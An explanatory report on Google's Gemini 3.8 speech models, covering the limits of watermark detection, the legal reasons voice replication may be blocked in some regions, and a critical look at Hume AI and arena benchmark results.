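Warning someone during a call is much harder. The detector would have to run automatically on phone-quality sound and reach a result before the listener acted. In the spread-spectrum example, half a second of clean audio was far too little for a reliable answer, and a phone line weakens the mark further. Because Google runs the detector on its own servers, the phone would also have to send private conversations there.

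Even a perfect detector would miss audio from fraudsters who run a downloadable model such as Qwen3-TTS on their own computers, because they can leave out any marking step. A phone that displayed "no watermark found" during such a call might make the sister more trusting. She would do better to hang up and call the historian's usual number.

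## Where voice replication is unavailable and the laws that apply

At launch, Google switched off voice replication in Google AI Studio in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), the United Kingdom, Switzerland, India, Texas and Illinois. This list comes from Actu Alt Plus' *Clonage de voix chez Google* (2026), an article on a small French news site. Keverenge named all of them except Switzerland, but introduced the list with "including", so the two reports don't conflict. Loupia's *Gemini 3.8* (2026) also reported that Google had excluded Europe. All three reports are from the day after the release, and Google may have changed the list since.

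The block covers only the copying of real voices. According to Actu Alt Plus, a developer in Paris can still design a voice from a description or use any of the ready-made ones. Google's list of available regions shows that AI Studio is also open in many of the blocked places, including Switzerland, Norway and Spain.

It is unclear whether Google also blocks replication through the API. According to Google's developer guide, replication is available in both the API and AI Studio, and Actu Alt Plus found no mention of a geographical limit in the API documentation. Google's servers could still reject a request from Paris. A developer there could test this by sending one, but a successful request wouldn't make the copying lawful.

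None of the reports explains whether the block depends on the user's location or the speaker's. The user's location is much easier to check, because a recording doesn't show where the speaker lives. If Google checks only the user's location, a publisher in New York could submit recordings of a historian in Chicago. Illinois law might still protect her, depending on how much of the activity took place in Illinois.

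### The likely reason for the block

Google did not explain why it made voice replication unavailable in these places, according to Actu Alt Plus. The most likely reason is the law on biometric data, meaning measurements of a person's body or behaviour that can identify them. Illinois and Texas both have laws that explicitly cover voiceprints, and Google has paid large settlements in both states. Europe, Britain and Switzerland also have special rules for biometric data. But this explanation is inferred from the list of places, and it fits some of them better than others.

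| Place | What triggers the biometric rules | Consent | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Collecting a voiceprint | Written release, after written notice | $1,000 per person for negligence, or $5,000 if reckless or intentional |
| Texas | Capturing a voiceprint for a commercial purpose | Notice and consent, not necessarily written | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| European Economic Area | Processing biometric data to identify a person uniquely | Usually explicit consent | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
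| United Kingdom | The same | The same | Up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Switzerland | Processing biometric data that uniquely identifies a person | Explicit, where the law requires consent | Fines of up to 250,000 francs, mainly for responsible individuals |
| India, under rules from 2011 | Collecting voice patterns measured for authentication | Written consent | Compensation for losses caused by careless security |

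Google's list doesn't include Washington State, although the state's 2017 biometric law also names voiceprints. That law excludes data generated from audio recordings, which may be why Google left replication available there. However, a later Washington law on health data covers voice recordings from which someone could extract an identifying template, and individuals can sue under it. Google therefore doesn't seem to have blocked replication in every place with a strict rule.

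### Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is unusually risky for companies because individuals can sue without showing harm. The state's supreme court confirmed this in 2019, in a case about an amusement park that collected a boy's thumbprint.

Before collecting a voiceprint, a company must tell the person in writing why it wants the voiceprint and how long it will keep it. The person must then sign a release. Since August 2024, the act has accepted electronic signatures, which it defines to include sounds, so a recorded statement might count as a signature. But a statement like the one Google prescribes for Chirp 3 leaves out how long Google will keep the voice. The speaker would still need a written notice, and if a publisher uploads the recordings for her, Google has to rely on the publisher to show her the notice.

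The act also forbids companies to sell, lease or otherwise profit from a voiceprint, even with the person's consent. This ban may apply to Google, which charges for speech in a replicated voice. Google could argue that it sells audio rather than the voiceprint, and some courts have applied the ban only to products that give customers access to biometric data or depend heavily on it. A voice-copying service is closer to that description than a fingerprint scanner that records when staff arrive at work.

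If Google collected voiceprints from 10,000 people in Illinois without a valid release, damages could reach $10 million for negligence or $50 million for recklessness. The potential total was once much larger because the state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that each scan was a separate violation. White Castle, the restaurant chain sued in that case, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. Illinois lawmakers responded in 2024 by limiting each person to one payment for repeated collection by the same method.

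In 2022, Google agreed to pay $100 million to settle claims under this law that Google Photos had grouped pictures of Illinois residents by their faces without proper consent.

### Texas

Only the attorney general can sue under Texas's biometric law. Ken Paxton did so in 2022, accusing Google of collecting voiceprints and face data through products such as Google Assistant and Google Photos. In May 2025, Google agreed to pay the state $1.375 billion without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement also covered claims about location tracking and private browsing, so the total doesn't show how much the biometric claims were worth.

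A later amendment to the Texas law, in force since 1 January 2026, exempts processing and storing biometric identifiers to develop or offer an AI system, unless someone uses the system to uniquely identify a specific individual. Voice replication seems to qualify because its purpose is to produce speech.

Google's consent check is harder to exempt because it is meant to recognise a speaker. Google could argue that the check falls under a separate exemption for AI systems that prevent fraud or identity theft. As the laws are written, Google therefore has less reason to block replication in Texas than in Illinois. It may be cautious after such an expensive settlement, particularly as no one knows how courts will interpret the new exemptions.

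### Europe, Britain and Switzerland

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies throughout the European Economic Area, and Britain kept very similar rules after leaving the EU. Under both, a recording of an identifiable person is personal data, so a company needs a legal basis to use it. If the company processes biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone, it must also qualify for one of a short list of exceptions. Explicit consent is the practical one for a voice-copying service.

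The speaker must be able to withdraw that consent as easily as she gave it. This is harder to arrange if a publisher holds the account, because Google would need to let the speaker contact it directly and prove that the voice is hers.

European law also requires companies to assess risky uses of personal data before starting them, and a regulator's questions can delay a product. Google postponed the EU launch of its Bard chatbot in June 2023 after Ireland's data protection authority said it had not received enough information, then launched it in the EU in July. The block on voice replication could also be temporary.

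Swiss law treats biometric data as sensitive if it uniquely identifies a person. Its fines are small for a company of Google's size, so fines alone probably don't explain a block in Switzerland. Companies often handle Switzerland together with the EU because the rules are similar, and Google may simply have done the same.

### India

The unavailability of voice replication in India is harder to explain by biometric law. India's 2011 data rules count "voice patterns" as biometrics only in connection with authentication. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, which will replace those rules, has no special category for biometric data. The government published the rules for the act in November 2025 and gave companies until May 2027 to meet the main duties.

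India's rules on synthetic media may matter more. Since 20 February 2026, online services that let people create realistic synthetic content have had to label it and, where technically feasible, attach permanent metadata with a unique identifier. For audio, the label is an opening spoken notice. Services must also use technical measures against unlawful content, including material that deceptively misrepresents someone's voice. A service that fails to comply can lose its protection from liability for what its users do.

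A spoken notice would be tolerable at the start of an audiobook but absurd before every sentence from a voice assistant. It is unclear how the rules apply to a company that supplies audio to other companies' programs through an API. The definition of synthetic content covers material that people are likely to mistake for a real person, and a replicated voice fits that description particularly well. Blocking replication would avoid the most obvious cases until the rules become clearer.

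### Whether copying a voice means taking a voiceprint

The Illinois and Texas laws mention voiceprints but don't define them. An ordinary recording isn't generally considered a voiceprint, because otherwise every voicemail service would be collecting biometric data. A voiceprint has to include something measured from the recording, and the dispute is about what kind of measurement counts.

If the 3.8 models turn the reference recording into a speaker embedding, there is a strong argument that Google collects a voiceprint, because the embedding could also identify the historian in a different recording. In 2022, a federal judge in Illinois let a customer's case against McDonald's over voice-ordering software at a drive-through go ahead. McDonald's used the software to take orders, but the customer alleged that it extracted features of his voice that could identify him.

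Google could answer that it uses the numbers only to generate speech. This would be more persuasive in Europe, where the stricter rules depend on why the data is processed, than in Illinois, where the ban on collecting a voiceprint without a release doesn't mention purpose. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Illinois act covers face data only if it can identify someone. That helped Meta, because the court found that the data could not identify the person who sued. It would help Google less, since a reference that reproduces a person's voice convincingly could probably identify that person.

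Google would have a better defence if the model uses audio tokens instead, because no step in making them is designed to capture the speaker's identity. A claimant would reply that the model can still extract that identity from the tokens, since otherwise it couldn't continue in the same voice. The legal answer may therefore depend on which method the model uses, which Google has not disclosed.

The consent check is more likely to count as using biometric data, whichever method the model uses, because it measures voices to tell speakers apart. On its help page for Voice Match, a related product that lets devices recognise their users, Google warns that voice models "may be considered biometric data in some areas".

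The check may involve biometric data under European law, even though it arguably doesn't identify anybody. It can show that the same woman made both recordings without revealing her name, but the European definition also includes data that can "confirm" a person's identity, and Google's systems may link the result to a customer account and a named speaker.

Without the consent check, Google would have a better argument that it collects no voiceprints, but strangers could copy people's voices more easily. Illinois law has no general exemption for companies that measure voices to prevent impersonation. Lawmakers who want safer voice cloning could add a narrow exemption that requires companies to delete the measurements as soon as the comparison is finished.

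### Laws against imitating a person

Other laws govern how people use a copied voice. They can apply even if nobody collected biometric data, for example when a human impressionist records an advertisement.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since 1 July 2024, protects a person's voice, whether real or simulated, against unauthorised commercial use. It can make liable both the person who publishes an imitation and a company that distributes a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice without permission. Gemini's speech models probably fall outside the provision on tools because they have many other uses and Google requires consent for replication.

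Google reportedly blocked replication in two American states, and biometric law explains this better than concern about imitation does. If Google were mainly worried about imitation, it would have had good reason to include California, where performers have long been able to sue over imitations of their voices, and Tennessee. Neither state was among the reported locations.

In January 2026, the former NPR host David Greene sued Google in California, alleging that a male podcast voice in its research tool NotebookLM imitated his. Google said the voice came from a paid actor. A court can decide such a dispute without determining whether anyone made a voiceprint of Greene.

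The proposed US NO FAKES Act would create a nationwide right over digital replicas of a person's voice or likeness. Senators reintroduced it in April 2025 with support from Google's YouTube, but it has not become law. Under that version, an adult's licence for a new replica would have to be in writing, describe the intended uses and last no more than ten years. The historian's contract with her publisher would have to meet those terms.

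Indian courts have also protected performers' voices. In 2024, the Bombay High Court ordered several companies to stop offering AI copies of the singer Arijit Singh's voice. The court relied on his personality rights, since India has no statute like Tennessee's.

### Duties to label synthetic audio

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide speech generators to mark the audio so that software can detect it. Actu Alt Plus notes that the act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026, less than two months before Google's announcement, but that nothing links the two events. Google released the 3.8 models after that date, so any extra time for older systems would not apply to them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

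These duties do not explain the European block well. They apply to all synthetic speech, including the ready-made and designed voices that Google still offers there. The block also covers Britain and Switzerland, which are not in the EU and have not adopted the AI Act. Google presumably intends the watermark in all Gemini audio to help it meet these duties.

Under Article 50, anyone who uses a replicated voice to make a deepfake must also disclose that the content is artificial. The act defines a deepfake as content that resembles a real person and would falsely appear authentic. Consent does not remove the duty to disclose. The historian's audiobook could count as a deepfake even though she made the copy herself, because listeners would believe she had read the book aloud.

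The act can also apply to companies outside the EU if people use the output in the EU. An American publisher that replicates the historian's voice in New York and sells the audiobook in France should plan to tell listeners that the narration is synthetic. For evidently artistic or creative works, the act allows a lighter disclosure that doesn't spoil the listener's enjoyment, such as a line in the credits. It is less clear whether a work of history would qualify.

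## Results on Hume AI's speech tests

Much of Google's evidence for the quality of the 3.8 models comes from tests from Hume AI, a company that builds speech software and measures how well other companies' models speak. According to Contrary Research, Alan Cowen founded Hume in March 2021, after leading a Google team in affective computing (software that deals with human emotion). Cowen has since returned to Google and wrote its announcement of the 3.8 models with one other person.

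Google DeepMind reports that Flash TTS and Flash-Lite TTS ranked first and second on Hume's Overall Quality Index, and that Flash TTS also ranked first on Hume's Voice Design Benchmark. The lead on the index is large, but the overall lead in voice design is too small to mean much. Google DeepMind gives no error margins for either.

### How Hume tests a speech model

Hume published its main benchmark, Real World VoiceEQ, in July 2026. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The text-to-speech part has 496 prompts, grouped under seven qualities. For acting, a model narrates an audiobook or tells a joke. For reliability, it reads out drug names and strings of letters and digits. For voice identity, it whispers or shouts, and listeners judge whether it still sounds like the same person.

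Each model generates every prompt three times, since two readings of the same text can differ. At least three people then rate each clip, usually from 1 to 5, without knowing which model made it. In an example from Hume AI's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ*, listeners gave Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS 4.00 for its intonation on a joke's punchline and gave Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS 1.00.

Ayllon and colleagues tested 31 system configurations this way and collected 785,679 ratings of 39,460 clips, or about 1,270 clips per configuration. They used each company's default voice and settings, so a publisher who picks a different voice may get a better or worse result.

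The researchers also had to combine tests that used different scales. They converted each result to a z-score:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is a model's average rating on one item, μ is the mean of all such ratings in that test, and σ is their standard deviation. A further step corrected for raters who were unusually strict or generous.

Hume uses people for this work because AI judges are unreliable on subjective questions. For expressive speech, the AI judges' scores had a correlation of 0.47 with human scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation fell to 0.25 without the tests in which the text or instructions gave away the right emotion.

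### What is known about the index

Google DeepMind labels the index "Overall Reliability x Expressiveness". It does not say how the index is calculated, how many clips were used, or whether people or software scored them.

In the July paper, Ayllon and colleagues report the seven qualities separately and argue that a single total would hide large differences between models. In August, Hume AI's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, listed no separate leaderboard for the index.

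The "x" suggests that the two scores are multiplied. If R is reliability and E is expressiveness, both between 0 and 1, the index would be

Q = R × E

Multiplying the scores penalises a model that is good at only one of the two qualities. Scores of 1.0 and 0.7 would give 0.70, while 0.85 on both would give 0.72, although both pairs average 0.85. If the formula is right, Flash TTS must have scored at least 0.920 on each quality.

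Those scores can't simply be the July ratings on a new scale. In July, Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS got 3.64 out of 5 for expressiveness and at most 3.89, the top score, for reliability. Divided by 5, these are 0.73 and 0.78, which have an average of 0.75 and a product of 0.57, but the model's index is 0.783. The index must therefore use other tests or another way of scoring, and 0.920 does not mean that Flash TTS is 92% of the way to perfect speech.

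### The index and the related scores

The table gives Google DeepMind's figures, in order of the index. A dash means that it published no score.

| Model | Overall Quality Index | Multi-speaker speech | Style tag control (single tag) | Human-like variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS | 0.920 | 4.14 | 4.34 | 4.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS | 0.914 | 4.10 | 4.32 | 4.51 |
| Cartesia Sonic 3.6 | 0.840 | — | 3.37 | 3.40 |
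| Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | 0.783 | 3.60 | 4.31 | 3.95 |
| ElevenLabs v3 conversational | 0.769 | — | 3.97 | 4.97 |
| OpenAI gpt-4o-mini-tts | 0.740 | — | — | 4.22 |
| ElevenLabs v3 | 0.706 | 3.85 | 3.89 | 5.00 |
| Inworld TTS-2 | 0.576 | — | 4.15 | 3.76 |

Flash TTS leads Cartesia's Sonic 3.6 by 0.080 on the index. That is nearly a quarter of the gap between the best and worst models in the table, so the lead is probably real. Flash TTS leads Flash-Lite TTS by only 0.006, so repeating the test could easily reverse their order.

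The index is hard to explain from the other three columns, even though Google DeepMind presents them together. Sonic 3.6 comes third on the index but last in both style tag control and human-like variation. Four models have an index score but no multi-speaker score, so the index can't require that test.

The margins in the July paper give a rough guide for comparing the scores in these columns. The leading models' averages in that paper mostly had a margin of ±0.02 to ±0.04. If two scores each have a margin of 0.04, their difference has a margin of about 0.06 (√(0.04² + 0.04²)). Researchers usually want a gap of about twice the margin before they trust it, so gaps below about 0.11 could be chance. The true threshold is probably higher, because each July average combined several tests, which usually narrows the margin.

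Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS clearly improved on multi-speaker speech, scoring 4.14 against 3.60 for Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS. It is now ahead of ElevenLabs v3, which scored 3.85. This fits Scenario's good results with two-speaker scenes.

Flash TTS scored 4.34 with a single style tag and its predecessor scored 4.31, although Google DeepMind promises control over delivery "with unprecedented precision". Any improvement must be in something this test doesn't cover, such as directions that combine several styles.

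ElevenLabs v3 leads Flash TTS in human-like variation, 5.00 to 4.58. The score falls if a voice changes either less or more from turn to turn than a human voice, so Flash TTS may sound too flat or too wild. If the scale ends at 5, an average of 5.00 would be odd for human ratings, because among many listeners somebody nearly always gives a 4. Software may have measured something like pitch and given full marks to any voice within the human range. In that case the yardstick for human ratings doesn't apply, but 0.42 is still a wide gap on a scale where the lowest score is 3.40.

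Google DeepMind also claims "major improvements in long-form stability" over Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, but none of the four columns directly measures performance on long recordings, the most important score for an audiobook publisher. In July, the open model Kokoro-82M had Hume's highest score for long-form speaker stability, 3.54, and no Gemini model was among the top four.

### The Voice Design Benchmark

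Hume's other test compares voices that models create from written descriptions. Google DeepMind lists voice design as a feature of Flash TTS only, which probably explains why Flash-Lite TTS has no score.

| Model | Accents | Voice qualities (single tag) | Overall, English | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash TTS | 60.8 | 74.6 | 71.4 | 3.82 |
| ElevenLabs Voice Design v3 | 45.4 | 76.6 | 70.8 | 3.65 |
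| Inworld Voice Design | 35.8 | 76.3 | 69.8 | 3.57 |

Flash TTS leads ElevenLabs by 15.4 points on accents but by only 0.6 overall, so accents either count for little in the overall score or offset weaker results elsewhere. Flash TTS is weaker on voice qualities and may be weaker on other measures too, since no single weighting of accents and voice qualities produces the overall scores of Google, ElevenLabs and Inworld. Accents would have to count for about 23% of Google's score, 19% of ElevenLabs' and 16% of Inworld's.

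Google DeepMind doesn't explain what a point means. If the scores are the percentage of clips that match the description, it is possible to estimate how many clips per model would make each gap convincing. For two scores p₁ and p₂, written as fractions, the number is roughly

n = 4 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Flash TTS against ElevenLabs | Gap in points | Clips needed per model |
|---|---|---|
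| Accents | 15.4 ahead | About 80 |
| Voice qualities | 2.0 behind | About 3,700 |
| Overall, English | 0.6 ahead | About 46,000 |

Hume's whole July benchmark used about 1,270 clips per configuration. A test of that size would easily confirm the lead on accents, but it could not show that Flash TTS is worse on voice qualities or better overall. If the points are averages of finer ratings, fewer clips would be enough, though confirming a lead of 0.6 would probably still take thousands.

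Based on these scores, a games studio that needs a Glaswegian character has good reason to try Flash TTS first. If it needs a husky voice and the accent doesn't matter, it has little reason to prefer any of the three.

### Which rivals Google included

Google compared its models with fairly recent competitors. These included Cartesia's Sonic 3.6, a later version than the 3.5 that Hume tested in July, and the same OpenAI and Inworld models that were on Hume's July list.

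The ElevenLabs comparison went out of date five days after Google's release, when Staniszewski and Dabkowski (2026) announced version 4 on 28 September in *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model*. ElevenLabs says version 4 has a new architecture and more natural dialogue between speakers, so Google's lead in multi-speaker speech may have shrunk or disappeared.

Google had less excuse for leaving out Fish Audio S2, which reached Hume's top five for four of the seven qualities in July, more than any other system. S2 may well appear further down the full index, but the published table doesn't show how close it came.

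### Hume's ties to Google

Cowen returned to Google as part of a deal in which Google DeepMind licensed Hume's technology and hired him and several of Hume's top engineers, according to PYMNTS's *Google Recruits Hume CEO Alan Cowen to Bolster Voice AI Efforts*, which cites a Wired report of 22 January 2026. Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Licenses Hume AI Tech and Hires CEO* puts the number of engineers at about seven. The licence is non-exclusive, so Hume can still supply other AI companies, and the company remains independent under a new chief executive, Andrew Ettinger.

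The companies did not disclose the financial terms, so outsiders can't tell whether Google still pays Hume for the licence or whether Cowen kept a stake in Hume, whose results he cites.

It is also unclear who ran the tests. *Google launches two benchmark-topping speech generation models* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Google evaluated the models itself, using Hume's benchmark. But according to Plushcap, a site that lists companies' blog posts, Hume announced on its blog a day after the release that Flash TTS had topped its Real World VoiceEQ leaderboard. Five days later, Hume published a post about Google's multi-speaker speech, subtitled "A case study in why private evaluations matter".

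"Private" could mean that Hume kept the test material secret, which would make the results more credible because Google couldn't have trained on it. It could also mean that Google commissioned the test, since Hume sells such work. Its *Human Feedback API* offers developers human ratings of their audio, and the company markets custom evaluations to leading AI labs.

The deal could favour Google in Hume's tests even if nobody cheated. Cowen and his engineers spent years at Hume deciding what makes speech expressive, and Google then hired them to work on Gemini's voices. A model built to their taste would probably score well on tests that reflect the same taste, even if audiobook listeners or bank callers cared more about something else. Google also chose which of Hume's scores to publish.

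In an earlier study by Hume AI, its own speech model, Octave, came first, winning 68% of its head-to-head matchups, ahead of ElevenLabs with 60.9%. That result may be correct, but a buyer would want to see it repeated by someone who wasn't selling one of the models.

Several facts weigh against these doubts. Hume's published method hides the models' names from raters, and Cowen is not among the paper's 14 authors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in 2025, before the deal, had the highest reliability score in July, so Google's models could do well on Hume's tests without help from former Hume staff. Not all the July results favored Google, since no Gemini model made the top five for voice identity. Google DeepMind also published the two scores on which ElevenLabs beats Flash TTS. But most of these points support the July benchmark, while Google's headline claim relies on an index whose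 formula is not in the July paper.

Agreement with an unrelated test would be better evidence, and a listening test that Askable Labs ran in September, before adding the 3.8 models, partly agrees with Hume's index. In English, both put Sonic 3.6 first and Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS second when the two new models are left out of the index. Askable Labs' test put Inworld TTS-2 just ahead of ElevenLabs v3, while the index has them in the opposite order. These results make the index more believable for the older models, but they can't confirm the new models' scores.

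## Results in blind listening tests and other outside tests

In a blind preference test, listeners hear two clips of the same text without knowing which model made which, and choose the one they prefer. They don't have to score clips on a scale such as 1 to 5, so organisers can ask large numbers of untrained people. Organisers turn the votes into Elo-style ratings, named after Arpad Elo's system for ranking chess players.

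Software gives every model a rating and adjusts the ratings until the win rates they predict fit the votes as closely as possible. If one model's rating is d points above another's, its expected win rate is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two models with equal ratings should each win half the time, and a model rated 70 points higher than another should win about 60% of the time. Only the gap matters, so adding 500 points to every rating would not change the expected win rates. Two models can be compared without being tested against each other, as long as both have been tested against some of the same models.

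Google DeepMind publishes ratings from a site called Voice Arena. In Japanese, Flash TTS has 1232 points and ElevenLabs v3 has 1048, so Flash TTS should beat it about 74% of the time. In English, Flash-Lite TTS has 1087 points and Flash TTS has 1061, so Flash-Lite TTS should win only 54% of the time.

### Voice Arena results in seven languages

A dash means that Google DeepMind gives no score.

| Model | English | Japanese | Brazilian Portuguese | Vietnamese | Modern Standard Arabic | Hindi | Mexican Spanish |
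|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash TTS | 1061 | 1232 | 1104 | 1135 | 1204 | 1106 | 1152 |
| Flash-Lite TTS | 1087 | 1152 | 1134 | 1156 | 1181 | 1076 | 1146 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | 1051 | 1148 | 1094 | 1099 | 1135 | 1086 | 1092 |
| Cartesia Sonic 3.6 | 1068 | — | 1080 | — | — | 1104 | 1089 |
| ElevenLabs v3 | 986 | 1048 | 1040 | 1043 | 1020 | 1052 | 1015 |
| OpenAI gpt-4o-mini-tts | 940 | 975 | 946 | 839 | 911 | 843 | 880 |

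Flash-Lite TTS, the cheaper model, outscores Flash TTS in English, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. Sonic 3.6 also outscores Flash TTS in English, but only by 7 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 51%. In Hindi, Flash-Lite TTS scores below both Sonic 3.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, which Google recommends replacing with Flash-Lite TTS.

Flash TTS improved on 3.1 Flash TTS by 84 points in Japanese and 69 in Arabic, but by only 10 in English and Portuguese. With a 10-point difference, an English listener would choose the new model over the old one about 51% of the time. The improvement on Hume's index was much larger, so its scores must reflect something that English-speaking voters hardly notice or care about.

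If the organisers calculated scores separately for each language, as is usual, the scores can't be compared between languages. Flash TTS's ratings of 1232 in Japanese and 1061 in English would then mean that it is further ahead of the other models in Japanese, not that it speaks Japanese better than English.

### Who runs the arena and how it counts votes

Google DeepMind doesn't identify the arena's owner or give vote counts, error margins or a rating scale. The arena is probably VoiceArena, which published *What 44,000 Human Votes Reveal About Where Text-to-Speech Models Actually Fail* in June 2026. That report is credited to "VoiceArena Research" and names no parent company. It covers every language in Google's table except Mexican Spanish.

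Its 44,387 votes compared nine models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS. Not counting ties, listeners voted on that model 1,847 times in Arabic, 1,516 in Hindi, 1,508 in Japanese, 1,239 in Portuguese, 899 in English and 873 in Vietnamese. All of these votes predate the 3.8 models, so they show the arena's size but not how many people have heard 3.8 Flash TTS there.

About 40% of the June comparisons ended in a tie. The formula doesn't allow for ties, so an organiser has to drop them or count each as half a win. VoiceArena published wins, losses and ties instead of ratings, which lets readers work out which method fits Google's table. The figures below show Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS's lead over two rivals.

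| Source of the estimate | Lead over ElevenLabs v3 | Lead over gpt-4o-mini-tts |
|---|---|---|
| June votes, each tie counted as half a win | 84 | 215 |
| June votes, ties dropped | 173 | 402 |
| Google's table, average of the six shared languages | 71 | 193 |

The first method comes close, while the second is far off. The calculation is rough because the models didn't all face the same opponents, but it suggests that the two arenas are the same and that the ratings use the standard scale, with ties counted as half-wins.

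A model's percentage can therefore be higher than the share of listeners who chose it. If 40% of listeners had no preference between Flash TTS and ElevenLabs v3 in Japanese, a 74% result for Flash TTS would mean that about 54% chose it and 6% chose ElevenLabs. If the same share had no preference in English, 34% would have chosen Flash-Lite TTS and 26% Flash TTS.

It is hard to tell how many of the small gaps are real. A similar ranking, the *Speech Arena Leaderboard* by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, gives a rough idea of the margins of error. In August, its margin was about ±16 points for models with a sample of around 1,600. If Google's models had the same margin in each language, the margin for the difference between two of them would be about 23 points. Flash-Lite TTS's leads over Flash TTS in English (26 points) and Portuguese (30) would just exceed that, but its lead in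 Vietnamese (21) would not. Flash TTS's 80-point lead over Flash-Lite TTS in Japanese is almost certainly real.

Votes in this arena reflect accuracy as well as a pleasant voice. In June, clips that a listener had flagged for severe mispronunciation won 5% of their comparisons and clips with added words won 8%, against 45% for clips with no flagged fault. Customer-service sentences, with their booking codes and reference numbers, had the highest rate of faults.

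### Pronunciation and provider voices at Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis' *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes the company's tests in much more detail than Google gives about Voice Arena. Artificial Analysis says it takes no payment for listing a model or for a favourable result. Most of its votes come from a paid panel, and the panel members for the English tests are native speakers living in the United States or Britain.

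In its Provider Voice Arena, each model speaks in up to eight of its maker's own voices, half male and half female, with American and British accents. Listeners must play a minimum part of both clips before voting and can't declare a tie. The company adjusts all clips to the same loudness because listeners might otherwise favor louder ones. It rates the models on the standard Elo scale, with one model's rating fixed at 1000.

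In a second test, Pronunciation Robustness, every model reads the same difficult sentences in one American voice. Reviewers judge the clips one at a time instead of in pairs, and at least three people judge nearly every clip. The sentences contain words such as "wound", which has two pronunciations, along with measurements like 6'2", email addresses, and names such as Arkansas. For each marked passage, reviewers say whether the model read it naturally and correctly, answering yes, no or "I could not tell". The score is the share of yeses among the yes and no answers, so 90 yeses, 6 noes and 4 undecided answers would give 94%.

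The 3.8 release reportedly came first in the pronunciation test at launch and second in the Provider Voice Arena. That pronunciation result would matter most to someone who needs drug names or order numbers read correctly in English. It would not show how well the release pronounces other languages or whether its speech sounds dull.

Leads in the arena have been small and short-lived. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that Fun-Realtime-TTS had the highest rating. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen Audio 3.0 TTS Plus tops the competition* later reported that Alibaba's model was two points ahead of Speechify's Simba 3.2, while Simba led by two points on the August leaderboard. Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS was third in August with 1,212, one point above the score Google advertised in April, but two models from July had overtaken it.

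By late November, another Alibaba model, Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS-Plus, led with 1349 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Best Provider Voice Text to Speech (TTS) Models*. If the scale had stayed the same since August, that model would beat Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS about 69% of the time.

### A test against human recordings

Askable Labs (2026), which collects human judgements of AI models, added Flash TTS to its VOICE-H test in October. The English version uses 100 emotional passages from real interviews. Each model generates speech from the words of a passage, and raters compare the models' versions with one another and with the original recording. Raters choose a strong preference, a weak preference or a tie, and explain their choice. The results come from 15,217 comparisons of 17 models and the human recordings. Flash-Lite TTS is not among the models.

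In English, the top four models are too close to separate. Eleven v4 is first with 1,109 points, followed by Flash TTS (2 points behind Eleven v4), Sonic 3.6 (3.5 behind) and Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS (20 behind). Askable Labs recalculated the gap between the top two many times with different random selections of raters. Eleven v4 could plausibly be anywhere from 24 points behind Flash TTS to 32 points ahead, so the test does not show which of the two is better.

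This result agrees well with Google's table for English. In both, Flash TTS and Sonic 3.6 are nearly tied, and Flash TTS is only slightly ahead of its predecessor. Two separate groups of listeners therefore found little improvement in how the new model reads ordinary English.

All four leaders also outscored the human recordings, but those recordings came from online interviews, some with crying babies or traffic in the background, and listeners complained about the sound quality. The result therefore doesn't mean that the models speak better than people, and a narrator recorded in a studio would have been much harder to outscore.

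The raters' comments help explain the close result between Flash TTS and Eleven v4, since the two have different faults.

| Complaint in English | Flash TTS | Eleven v4 |
|---|---|---|
| Character of the voice, such as sounding robotic | 2.9 per 100 appearances | 3.6 per 100 appearances |
| Hesitations and pauses | 2.5 per 100 appearances | 0.9 per 100 appearances |
| Too dramatic | 13 comments on 466 losses | 34 comments on 420 losses |
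| Too flat | 13 comments on 466 losses | 6 comments on 420 losses |

Flash TTS drew fewer complaints about the character of its voice than any other model in the test. Its timing is weaker, and one French listener said that it paused too long and too noticeably at commas. Removing some commas might help, although nobody appears to have tested this.

Flash TTS came second in Spanish and fourth in French, according to Askable Labs' *VOICE-H* leaderboard and the October results. It scored above 3.1 Flash TTS in both, but again the differences were too small to be sure of.

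In the English test, the clip on the right of the screen won 53.9% of the votes that weren't ties, which shows how weak many preferences are. This advantage was worth about 27 points on the standard scale, as much as the gap between Flash-Lite TTS and Flash TTS in English on Voice Arena. Askable Labs randomised the sides, so no model should have benefited much.

### What listeners were not asked

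Listeners in all of these tests voted on short clips. Voice Arena uses single sentences. The average English passage in VOICE-H has 645 characters, or about 47 seconds of speech at the reading speed that Artificial Analysis assumes in its price calculations. Users of the earlier Gemini models complained of faults that began several minutes into a recording. Clips this short could not contain such faults, so the results show an audiobook publisher only how the first page will sound.

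The votes also don't measure how well a model follows directions about delivery. The published methods describe models reading a text and don't mention instructions to whisper or sound tired. A listener who doesn't know that a producer asked for a tired voice may well prefer a lively one. Hume's test of style tags is more relevant here.

They also don't measure how closely a replicated voice resembles its owner's. The closest test is Artificial Analysis' Controlled Voice Arena, in which every model clones the same professionally recorded speakers, so a model can't win merely because its maker hired an actor with a lovely voice. But listeners still vote for the clip they prefer, so a clone that smoothed out a speaker's lisp could beat a more faithful one, even though someone who knows the speaker would choose the latter.

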